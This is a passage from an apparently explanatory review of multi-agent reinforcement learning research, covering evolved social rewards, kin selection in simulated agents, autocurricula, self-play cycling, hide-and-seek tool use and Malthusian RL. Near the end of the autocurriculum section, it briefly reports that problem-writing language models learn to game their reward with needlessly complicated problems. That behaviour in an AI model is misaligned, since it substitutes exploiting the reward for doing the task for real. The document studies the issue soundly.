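Suppose the agent's own number is 10 and the others' are 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average 3. If w₁ ignores the agent's own number and averages the others', then v₁ = 0.1 adds 0.3 to the agent's reward, which is close to a fixed prosocial weight. If w₂ subtracts the others' average from the agent's own number, then v₂ = −0.05 subtracts 0.35 from the reward, which resembles guilt. Other values would make the agent envious, spiteful or indifferent, so the formula itself doesn't favour cooperation.

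Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The backward-looking version uses a running total of each player's past rewards. This total keeps 97.5 per cent of its value at each step, so the effect of an apple halves about every 27 steps. The forward-looking version uses each player's estimate of the game reward it is about to earn.

A population of 50 agents played 500 five-player games in parallel. Agents learned their policies from the total reward. At the same time, an evolutionary procedure copied successful agents, including what they had learned, and slightly changed the copies' learning rate, tendency to explore and reward network values. Success was measured by apples collected minus fines, averaged over roughly the last 1,000 games. The social term didn't count towards success. If it had, reward networks could have spread by producing large rewards regardless of how well agents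 did in the game.

### Whose success counts

The conditions differed in which agents played together and in whose return determined which reward networks spread. The results below are for the backward-looking version.

| Reward network | Matching | Network selected on | Total return in Cleanup | Total return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators together | – | About 0 | About 400 |
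| One per agent | Random | Agent's own return | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Agent's own return | High | High |
| One for all five players | Random | Group's total return | High | High |

The selfish score of 400 in Harvest is what five agents get by taking apples as fast as they can, so it doesn't indicate partial restraint. The high returns in the table about matched those from hand-designed inequity aversion.

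To see why the results differ, suppose a reward network makes its agent clean the river. The agent then gets 20 fewer apples, and each of the other four players gets 15 more.

With random matching, cleaners and non-cleaners have about the same number of cleaners among their partners, so both benefit equally from other agents' cleaning. The cleaner is still 20 apples behind, so selection on individual return removes its reward network.

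If cleaners play only with cleaners, which biologists call assortative matching, each gets 60 apples from the other four players' cleaning and loses 20 by doing its own. It ends up with 40 more apples than an agent in a group where nobody cleans, so the same selection on individual return now favours cleaning.

When all five players have the same reward network, the group gains 200 apples, and selection on the group's total return favours the network.

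Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to group selection, but sharing the network could have been enough for cooperation to evolve. All five players in a group use the same network, so their average return is always one fifth of the group's total, and selecting on either would rank the networks in the same order. Players with a selfish reward network never play against players with a cooperative one, which amounts to perfect assortative matching. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the players' relatedness is 1 with respect to their reward networks. The experiment therefore shows that selection can find a reward function that makes groups successful, but not that this function could survive among agents with selfish ones.

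Matching cooperators together did not help agents without a reward network. An agent that cleans will get better partners in its next game, but it learns only from rewards in the current one. Evolution could account for this benefit because it averaged results over many games. However, it could only copy policies that happened to clean, and further learning from selfish rewards probably trained the copies to stop cleaning. A reward network persists while policies change, so selection has a more stable trait to act on.

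Assortative matching also requires a reliable sign of who cooperates. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how many steps they spent cleaning in the last game. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their return fell below the group's average. This measure is cruder because an agent that is bad at finding apples would also look cooperative. Wang and colleagues developed the shared network partly because most environments have no such signal.

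### What kind of concern evolved

The backward-looking networks did better than the forward-looking ones and were more stable, probably because the forward-looking version is of little use until agents have learned to predict their rewards, while past rewards are available from the start.

In Harvest, groups that shared a backward-looking network ate apples slowly and divided them very equally. Agents with individual or forward-looking networks fined one another more, which lowered their returns. In Cleanup, rewards were less equal even when the group did well, which is consistent with some agents cleaning more than others.

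The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to react when others took too many apples. This fits the finding that guilt worked best in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, but it is only an interpretation of the final weights. The input weights took arbitrary positive values, so the networks are hard to interpret in detail.

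### Estimating rewards that agents can't see

Wang and colleagues' agents knew one another's rewards exactly, which real agents would rarely be able to do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested a way to do without this knowledge, although they used hand-designed preferences instead of evolved ones. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

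In a five-player version of Cleanup, selfish learners rarely cleaned. Agents that estimated one another's rewards did about as well as agents that had the same social preferences and knew the true rewards. The most productive group knew the true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that combined inequity aversion with estimated rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

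These inequity-averse agents also had to estimate how well others would do in the future. An agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that has just cleaned, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, these estimates became misleading and cooperation collapsed. A simpler preference for others to do well still worked when it was added to the policy update instead of the reward.

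In Harvest, agents given others' true rewards collected more than agents given estimates. The method removes the need to share rewards, but agents still need access to one another's observations and actions during training.

### Parents that feed their young

Taylor-Davies and colleagues built a world with no reward function and no score that decides who reproduces. Its 100-by-100 grid holds up to 2,500 agents and starts with 2,000, each with a random neural network. The network chooses actions from an 11-by-11 view and never changes during the agent's life, so behaviour can improve only through evolution.

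Agents get 20 units of energy from each plant they eat. They lose 0.1 units per step, plus 1 unit for each action other than staying idle, and die if their energy falls below zero. An agent with at least 85 units can spend 30 of them to have a child if the world isn't full. The child starts with 65 units and a slightly altered copy of its parent's network.

Agents can also feed another agent directly in front of them, which transfers 20 units of energy, the amount in one plant. This is two thirds of the energy needed to produce another child. Because a child is nearly a copy of its parent, a network that makes parents feed their children can still spread if the food helps the children more than losing it harms the parents. Agents younger than 100 steps are infants and can't reproduce. An infant that acts at every step without eating runs out of energy after about 60 steps.

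The researchers varied how much infants needed food from others by giving them less energy from each plant in some runs, making their attempts to eat sometimes fail in others, and making their attempts to move sometimes fail in others. Adults kept their normal abilities, so giving food away should have disadvantaged them about as much in every setting. Tests without the feeding action confirmed that fewer infants generally survived in harsher settings. The researchers then ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps with feeding allowed.

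They estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of infants that did and didn't receive food. They measured selectivity as the share of feedings that went from parent to child minus the share expected by chance. If 60 per cent of feedings went to the feeder's own children, and those children made up 40 per cent of the agents it faced, selectivity was 0.2. Without this correction, infants that could barely move would have made feeding look selective just because they stayed near their parents.

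Feeding was more common and more selective when it benefited infants more. The relationships were statistically significant for all three kinds of hardship, but the benefit explained only a modest part of the variation between runs:

| Hardship for infants | Variation in amount explained | Variation in selectivity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Less energy from plants | 31% | 14% |
| Eating sometimes fails | 14% | 4% |
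| Moving sometimes fails | 30% | 25% |
| All runs combined | 25% | 12% |

(The regressions used the logarithms of amount and selectivity.)

The estimated benefit may also be too high. Infants that die early have less time to receive food, so fed infants would live longer on average even if the food made no difference.

The link between the amount of feeding and its selectivity was much stronger, with selectivity explaining 71 per cent of the variation in amount. This is good evidence for kin selection, because it suggests that feeding became common mainly where it went to the feeder's own children. The experiment is also a harder test than the network experiment by Rosseau and colleagues, where relatives never competed, because here a child born beside its parent eats from the same plants. But relatedness between parent and child was always close to 1, so the experiment gives little evidence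 about how agents would treat more distant relatives.

### Recognition and distance

Agents could see whether another agent was an infant and whether it was their own child. Taylor-Davies and colleagues repeated the experiment without the second cue, so parents could no longer tell their own infants from others. In separate runs, they kept this cue but placed newborns at random locations instead of beside their parents.

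With either change, how much and how selectively agents fed others depended less on the benefit of feeding. Random birthplaces had a considerably larger effect, and the researchers conclude that limited dispersal mattered more than recognition.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because random birthplaces disrupt both mechanisms, while hiding kinship disrupts only one. An 11-by-11 view covers only about 1 per cent of the map, so a newborn placed at random will almost always start out of its parent's sight. The parent can still recognise its child but seldom gets the chance. The experiment does show that parents can evolve to feed their young without recognising them, as long as the infants nearby are often their own.

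### What the researchers still had to supply

Wang and colleagues replaced hand-picked social weights with evolved ones, but they still chose how to match agents and whose return to count, supplied the game rewards, and let agents see one another's rewards. Taylor-Davies and colleagues didn't have to assign credit for success, because a network that kept its carriers and their descendants alive remained in the population. But they did provide a feeding action, label infants and offspring, and have infants born beside their parent.

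The two experiments also produced behaviour of different complexity. Feeding is a single action that an agent can take as soon as it faces an infant, while cleaning the river requires a long series of actions that brings a reward later. Agents without memory or learning could evolve to feed their young, but this doesn't show that the same process could solve a game like Cleanup.

### Rewards that evolve without a fitness score

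*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) is the closest later work that combines an evolving reward function with learning in a world of births and deaths. It simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each newborn inherited four reward weights from its parent, with small mutations, but learned its behaviour from scratch. The weights set how rewarding it was to eat, move, be near prey and be near predators. Agents reproduced when they had enough energy, and the simulation never scored groups or matched cooperators with one another.

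In most runs under the standard settings, prey evolved to find other prey rewarding. In one run, two lineages coexisted for millions of steps. One lived in larger groups. The other was more solitary, turned away from predators more sharply, and eventually became more numerous. Attraction to other prey was stronger when predators were better at catching prey and weaker when food was scarce. In runs with stationary pits instead of predators, agents always evolved to avoid one another.

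Each setting had only five usable runs. The researchers excluded runs in which a population died out, including eight of 13 at the highest food level.

The evolved reward also depends on how close others are, not on how well they are doing. A prey animal could find company rewarding while its neighbours starved, so the result shows that sociability can evolve but doesn't show that concern for others' outcomes can. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which learning agents evolve a weight on others' gains without group selection or imposed matching.

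### Do cooperators have to meet one another?

Cooperators can end up together more often without a program that ranks them. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies learners that follow a rule called Out-For-Tat, under which an agent stays with a partner only if both cooperated in the last round. Suppose half the population cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. Two of the more cooperative agents stay together for about five rounds on average, while a mixed pair usually separates after one. Over a long episode, a more cooperative agent spends about 83 per cent of its rounds with others of its kind, while an agent that always defects spends half of its rounds with them.

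Concern for others can also evolve under random matching if agents know how much their partners care. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), each agent inherits a weight δ on its partner's payoff but reproduces according to its own payoff alone. Agents know each other's weights and choose the best moves given those weights, without any learning.

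R is the payoff when both agents cooperate, P when both defect, T for exploiting a cooperator, and S for being exploited. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S). With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, so an agent with δ = 0.15 will cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector. Two such agents can earn 4.5 each, and a selfish agent can't exploit them.

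This works only if R + P is greater than T + S. In the benefit-cost game the two sums are equal, so the thresholds coincide and every agent either always cooperates or always defects. Random matching then favours the defectors. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations with T = 5, cooperation evolved once R exceeded 4, which matches this condition if P is 1 point higher than S.

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker form of cooperation among randomly paired programs that had neither memory nor knowledge of their partners. The population was 16,384 short programs that started as random code. Programs received energy each round, spent it to run, and reproduced by overwriting their partner's code with their own. They could also steal energy, but a fifth of what they took was lost.

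Stealing remained uncommon but didn't disappear. In tests that made it easier to evolve, an average of 8 to 31 per cent of programs stole, depending on how much energy each theft took. The efficiency of stealing made little difference, so the lost energy can't fully explain why stealing was uncommon.

A simpler model suggests that the timing of reproduction matters. If a program's energy after an encounter determines whether it reproduces, thieves benefit immediately and take over. If a program instead copies itself onto its partner before they interact, thieves steal from other thieves and cooperators interact with other cooperators. This has the same effect as assortative matching, even though pairing is random. Cooperation also won when programs reproduced after interacting, as long as their energy before the encounter determined which one reproduced.

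"Cooperation" in this experiment means only that a program doesn't steal, since it still erases its partner when it reproduces. When some locations supplied more energy than others, randomly paired populations remained simple and low on energy, while programs that interacted only with their neighbours became more complex and kept much more energy.

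## What is an autocurriculum, and when does it keep producing new problems?

A reinforcement learner stops improving once it has mastered its task, so a researcher who wants further progress has to build a harder one. Designing enough good tasks takes so much work that it holds back research, a difficulty that Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They suggest letting learners create tasks for one another.

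Their first example is a version of Go for one player, who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. A challenge can be an opportunity as well as a threat. For example, an animal that reaches an empty island may find that a way of feeding that failed on the crowded mainland now works. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, which a teacher or researcher usually designs. In an autocurriculum, the challenges come from the learners themselves, because when one adapts, it changes what works for the others. The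 learners can also be evolving species or whole societies.

Reinforcement learners normally have to give up some reward to explore, for instance by occasionally acting at random. In an autocurriculum, they can also explore while choosing only the actions they estimate to be best. Suppose an agent always harvests the nearest patch of apples, and its rivals learn to get there first. The agent now gets fewer apples there, so it goes elsewhere and sees parts of the map it has never visited. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

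When a rival in a grid game changes strategy, an agent may have to train for a long time to adapt. If its rivals start shooting, for example, it has to learn a whole sequence of movements to avoid them.

### Rivals outside, conflicts inside

An adapting unit can face challenges from outside competitors, as when prey become faster and predators have to catch up. Challenges can also come from conflict among the unit's own parts. Cancer cells harm the body by multiplying, and an insect colony can suffer if its workers lay their own eggs.

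Social dilemmas are inner challenges for a group. If everyone overuses a commons, one member's restraint is too little to save it, so the group has to change many members' behaviour at once. It can do this with an institution, which is a system of rules, norms or beliefs, such as punishing those who take too much. Leibo and colleagues see a hint of such an institution in the Harvest game, where envious agents fined greedy ones. But the envy term in those agents' reward already made fining worthwhile, so the group never had to work out who would take on the burden of punishing.

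Without such a term, punishing is itself a public good, and each member would rather leave it to others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how this undermines cooperation among learners. Ten agents can contribute to a public good, free-ride on it, or stay out and receive 1 point. A contribution costs 1 point and adds 3 to the good, which all participants share equally. If all ten take part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 points from its own contribution, so it would gain 0.7 by free-riding.

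A fourth option is to contribute and also punish. This costs the punisher 0.35 for each free-rider, and the free-rider loses 2. A single punisher is therefore enough to make free-riding unprofitable. But if there are three free-riders, the punisher ends up 1.05 points behind an agent that contributes without punishing. If dⱼ is the probability that agent j free-rides, then

expected reward for punishing − expected reward for contributing = −0.35 Σⱼ dⱼ

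where the sum runs over the other nine agents. The difference is negative whenever anyone might free-ride, so learners gradually stop punishing. Free-riding then pays again, and cooperation collapses. In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, this happened from every starting point.

The group could also punish contributors who don't punish. With this addition, one of three training runs settled on stable cooperation. But *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that the same problem can return when agents punish free-riders but leave it to others to punish the contributors who don't.

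### Does every solution create another dilemma?

Leibo and colleagues propose that social dilemmas have a "no free lunch" property, meaning that solving one creates another somewhere else. For example, a society that hires watchmen needs someone to supervise them, and then someone to supervise the supervisors. Leibo and colleagues expect these problems to grow in scope and complexity, so a group's internal conflicts could generate an autocurriculum.

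They discuss three kinds of model that seem to avoid this. In the first, punishers lose little once cooperation is established. In the game above, for instance, a punisher loses no points if nobody free-rides. Leibo and colleagues reply that punishers can still lose a lot by looking for offenders, even when there are none. If monitoring lowered their scores by 0.1 points per round, punishers would always be at least 0.1 behind.

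In the second kind of model, many members punish together, so the burden on each is small. These models leave out the effort of organising joint punishment, which can be considerable in real communities that manage shared resources. The third kind links a member's behaviour in one situation to its reputation in others. Someone then has to keep track of reputations, and members have a reason to inflate their own.

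These replies show that each solution has a drawback, but not that the next dilemma is as serious as the last. A fishery with a thousand boats might need ten wardens and one inspector. Supervising the inspector is a real problem, but a much smaller one than the original, so the chain could produce ever smaller problems instead of harder ones. Leibo and colleagues list as open questions whether anyone can formalise the property and which experiments could test it.

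Dong and colleagues propose a different solution, based on the human tendency to associate with similar people. In their model, contributors and punishers behave alike towards the public good, so the researchers made the smaller group switch to the larger one's behaviour with a probability of 0.2. Cooperation then lasted if enough agents were punishers at the start. But the researchers imposed the switching and the agents didn't have to sustain it themselves, so this isn't a counterexample to the no-free-lunch claim.

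### Adapting for ever without improving

Learners can keep giving each other new challenges without getting any better. For example, an agent might learn rock-paper-scissors by self-play, with each new version trained to beat the one before. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. After 300 rounds of training, every new version has beaten its predecessor, but the latest one plays rock, like the first, and loses to paper every time.

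In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain when self-play leads to real progress. They study two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and prove that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines the result. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others.

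For example, suppose agent B's rating is 1 point above A's, and C's is 1 point above B's. The cyclic part adds k points to B's margin over A, to C's over B, and to A's over C. C's total margin over A is then 2 − k. If k is 1, C beats A by 1 point, and moving from A to B to C is progress. If k is 3, A beats C by 1 point, so a learner that has reached C does best by going back to A, even though C has the higher rating.

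Such cycles are common in games about dividing limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, each player distributes coins over several areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. With ten coins and three areas, (5, 5, 0) beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0).

Social dilemmas can also produce cycles. In the public goods game of Dong and colleagues, before they added punishment, free-riders took advantage of contributors until the shared good was worth less than the 1 point for staying out, so agents left. With fewer than three participants, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, so contributing becomes attractive again and the cycle restarts. Most of the time, almost nobody took part.

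Forgetting can cause similar loops in games that do allow progress. If an agent trains only against its latest opponents, it may lose the ability to beat older ones, and a strategy abandoned long ago can work again. But Leibo and colleagues note that some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, rediscovered several opening patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

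### Memory and varied opponents

The usual remedy for cycling is to train each new agent against many earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that has already played rock and then paper next faces an equal mix of the two. Paper wins by 0.5 points per game on average against this mix, and scissors only breaks even, so the learner stays with paper. After one more round, scissors does as well as paper. As the history grows, it approaches an equal mix of all three moves, and the most any new choice can gain shrinks towards zero. The population becomes hard to exploit, but it also has almost nothing left to learn.

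*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found some of both effects in Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and an evolutionary procedure selected a new champion in each round. When champions had to beat the previous ten champions instead of only the last, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77 per cent.

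Later champions also did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. But their behaviour became more alike across 96 separate runs, even though their code remained just as varied. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents as the history grows. The convergence between runs was more surprising, although it was weak and visible only when they combined many runs. Memory made the programs more robust and reduced repetition, but it did not keep producing new strategies.

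Balduzzi and colleagues tried to keep a population varied after it reaches an equilibrium. One existing method trains each new agent against the population's equilibrium mixture, but it stops making progress if that mixture is unbeatable. Balduzzi and colleagues instead train each agent in the mixture only against opponents it beats or ties with, so it develops its strengths. Training agents on their weaknesses would make them more alike, since a rock player that practises against paper becomes more like scissors.

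In Colonel Blotto and a related game, their method produced stronger populations than self-play and two other methods with the same amount of training. Self-play did worst when the researchers counted only its final agent. When they counted all the agents it had produced, it did slightly better than the two other methods in Blotto, so part of the benefit comes from keeping old agents.

How long learning can continue also depends on the game. Leibo and colleagues expected agents in small games to settle near an equilibrium, but thought that self-play does seem to keep producing innovations in games as large as Go and chess. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, including Leibo, were more cautious in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that as players of two-player competitive games get better, viable strategies narrow to a few that beat one another in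 a cycle. They conclude that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", in which new inventions keep building on earlier ones.

They see more potential where agents have lasting relationships. Reciprocity gives agents a reason to cheat, which gives others a reason to detect cheaters, which in turn gives cheaters a reason to evade detection. But they caution that groups can also get stuck in an equilibrium of this kind.

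### Why human culture might escape the cycle

Other animals compete and cooperate too, so autocurricula alone can't explain why only humans have accumulated so much technology. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the difference is cultural memory. People copy successful inventions, which lets the population grow. Growth increases competition for resources, and competition encourages further inventions. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill because a single expert dies.

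A second proposed feedback loop is based on conflict within groups. In this account, early human groups punished violent members, sometimes by killing them, which over generations may have made people less aggressive and more tolerant of strangers. Greater tolerance made it easier to develop language, which made it easier to agree on whom to punish.

Both loops are hypotheses about human history, and Leibo and colleagues leave open how to recreate them in a computer. Copying may not be enough, because, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, imitators can do better than inventors when inventing takes a lot of effort, and the group then invents less. Current imitation-learning algorithms also can copy only behaviour that somebody already shows.

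### Harder problems and useful ones

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) argues that a growing supply of new or harder tasks makes an autocurriculum open-ended only if agents gain skills they can reuse across many kinds of task. Otherwise, it argues, agents may learn fragile tricks through self-play.

The evidence for a continuing arms race can also be ambiguous. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes attackers and defenders that keep adapting to each other, while the defenders' survival time rises and falls around an upward trend. However, the published curve is an illustration, not data from a training run, and a cycle could also produce such ups and downs.

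Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, offer a formal criterion. For each level of reward, they calculate the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward of A is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's choice of action, and I measures how much the choice depends on those facts. An environment is open-ended if an agent can keep improving in a way that makes I, averaged over time, grow in proportion to the time spent learning. Novelty isn't sufficient, because an agent can keep discovering new facts that don't help it earn more reward.

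They apply this to bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and the rewards follow fixed odds. A bandit with a finite number of actions is never open-ended. For example, there are 66 ways to distribute ten coins over three areas, and about 6 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Even a bandit with infinitely many actions isn't open-ended if the agent can't learn anything about the other actions from the value of one.

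Their example of an open-ended bandit is an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, usually a negative one, but about one in six is worth turning on. An agent that considers only the first 20 can use at most 20 bits of information. An agent that slowly extends its search can keep improving without limit, while one that considers every switch at once turns on far too many bad ones. The designer must still decide how fast the search should expand, so part of the problem problem remains. The definition also doesn't cover environments that change, so it excludes those with other learning agents.

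Language models that train on problems they set themselves provide a practical test of whether an autocurriculum keeps producing new problems. Typically, one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and the writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the writer eventually learns to exploit this reward by producing needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a form of cycling in which each batch contains varied problems, but later batches repeat the same kinds.

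Some researchers try to prevent this by using outside information. In *SCOPE* (2026), for example, the problem-writer bases its questions on documents that the solver can't see and has to search for. This may keep the problems useful for longer, but the new material comes from the documents rather than the interaction between the models.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have formally shown when learners in a social dilemma will keep creating new problems for one another.

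### A shifting curriculum among relatives

Rosseau and colleagues expect the inclusive reward to add a new source of challenges because an agent's allies can change as the population changes. In earlier autocurricula, such as hide-and-seek games, the teams stayed fixed.

Suppose an agent has a spare meal. If food is plentiful, giving the meal to a distant relative with h = 0.2 adds a little to the agent's inclusive reward, and the agent loses nothing. If food is scarce, the same meal could save a relative with h = 0.8, so giving it to the distant one means losing 0.6 times the meal's value. A successful family therefore creates a problem for itself, because as it grows it uses up the food, and members who used to help one another become rivals. (Malthusian reinforcement learning also uses the growth of successful populations to create pressure, but without relatedness.) The families that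 survive then determine who will be related to whom in the next generation, so agents have to learn again whom to help.

Rosseau and colleagues argue that this could make strategies keep growing more complex, limited only by the environment and the agents' ability to learn. This is still a hypothesis, because the populations in their experiments were fixed and learning ended once each agent had found its best response.

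Their argument explains why the challenges would change, but not why they would get harder. A population could grow until food runs out, split into hostile families, shrink, become friendly again, and repeat the cycle. Mutation would keep creating new genotypes, but these wouldn't necessarily pose new problems. A mutant that is related to everyone in the same way as its predecessor gives other agents the same reasons to help or attack it. The training plan also doesn't include matches against older populations, so agents could forget how to deal with strategies that have died out. Placing later agents in a world with copies of earlier ones would show whether the later agents had improved.

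## What social behaviour have autocurricula produced in experiments?

The best-known autocurriculum experiment is a game of hide-and-seek in which each team has to solve problems created by the other. Other experiments more closely resemble social dilemmas, because they crowd agents together or give a group tasks that earn its members no reward.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. After that, every hider got 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of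 sight, and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents lost 10 points if they strayed too far. They earned nothing directly for using boxes or ramps.

All the agents used the same policy network, so they played against copies of themselves. The two sides kept finding answers to each other's strategies:

| Strategy | Side | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
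| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building a fort from locked boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Instead, seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

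Baker and colleagues think this game probably can't produce more than six strategies. How far the agents got also depended on the training conditions. In a timed run, agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to learn to lock the ramps away, and runs with a quarter as much experience per update never succeeded. The agents weren't fully independent learners, because during training a second network estimated future rewards from the full state of the game, including things the agents couldn't see. When the researchers restricted this network to what each agent saw, the same amount of computing wasn't enough for the hiders to learn to defend against ramps.

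### Teamwork without a dilemma

Hiders learned to divide the work, often with each one bringing a box to the fort. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

A variant of the game produced more elaborate teamwork. Seekers earned points by eating food, and hiders lost points when the seekers ate. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move. The third hider followed at a distance and helped wall the seekers in with boxes, without blocking its team-mates' way out. The researchers had expected the three hiders to build a large fort around the food.

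But the agents had to learn only how to work with their team-mates, since the reward gave them no reason not to. All members of a team got the same points, so each agent in effect gave its team-mates' rewards full weight and its opponents' rewards a negative weight. If each hider had earned points only for its own hiding, one might have gained by sealing the fort before its partner got in. Under the actual rule, both would lose points if the partner was left in view.

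The arms race didn't require teamwork either, since all six strategies also appeared in one-against-one games on maps with random walls. On maps without walls, one-against-one games produced only two strategies, while games with teams of one to three produced four. Teamwork may explain this difference, but so may the more varied experience that agents got from playing in teams of different sizes.

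### Did the agents learn anything they could use elsewhere?

Another way to make agents try new things is to reward exploration itself, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues tested a version that counts how often an agent has reached each state and rewards the agent for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, a single agent moved around and shifted boxes a lot. When it also covered the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything a group of agents could observe, the agents moved boxes much less. A method designed for more complex observations did only slightly better.

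Exploration rewards required the designer to decide which features of the world were interesting, whereas competition led agents to move the boxes without this help. But movement is a crude measure of useful behaviour, since pushing a box at random counts as much as building with it. The designers of hide-and-seek also gave the agents objects useful for hiding.

The researchers then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same kind of world, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents first trained to explore at tracking how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall.

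Although hide-and-seek agents had built forts in millions of games, they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and ended up with the same score. Baker and colleagues suspect that hide-and-seek taught the agents useful ways of representing their surroundings, but that their building skills were too closely tied to the game to carry over.

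### Populations that grow when they succeed

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) made the number of agents depend on the agents' success, unlike in hide-and-seek. They named their method after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. They hoped that crowding would keep forcing agents to find new ways to earn reward.

The method runs many copies of a game, called islands. Agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one policy network. Before each episode, the program assigns every member of a species to an island at random, with probability μ(k) for island k. These probabilities come from adjustable weights:

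μ(k) = exp(wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

After the episode, each weight changes by

Δwₖ = α μ(k) (Fₖ − F̄), where Fₖ = φₖ − η log μ(k)

Here φₖ is the average reward of the species' members on island k, F̄ is the average of F over the islands, weighted by μ, and α sets the speed of change. More of the species' members therefore go to islands where they have done well. The term −η log μ(k) is a bonus for islands where the species is rare, so that it doesn't vanish from them. If average rewards stayed fixed, an island whose average reward was η higher than another's would end up with about 2.7 times as many members. In practice, rewards change as an island fills up, which creates new problems for the agents.

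The total number of agents stays constant, so a species can grow on one island only by shrinking on others. Leibo and colleagues compare this to migration. Each agent learns only from its own reward.

### Crowding as a reason to explore

In the first game, Clamity, agents start as swimming larvae in the middle of a map and can settle as clams at any time. A settled clam can't move again. It grows a shell and collects food until the episode ends after 250 steps, but gets nothing if its shell touches another clam's. Richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away, usually out of sight.

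A larva learning alone gets stuck because settling immediately always looks better than settling a little later. If it swims for 15 steps and then settles on ordinary ground, it loses 15 steps of food, so it would have to go through many worse outcomes before finding a rich spot. When many larvae start together, those that settle in the middle touch other shells and get no reward. Swimming away then brings an immediate gain, and some agents eventually reach the rich spots.

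When Leibo and colleagues tested individuals from the trained species alone on an empty map, the individuals swam to the rich spots and settled there, although most of their experience came from crowded islands. Agents trained alone never learned to do this without an added reward for curiosity, and with it they found the spots only occasionally.

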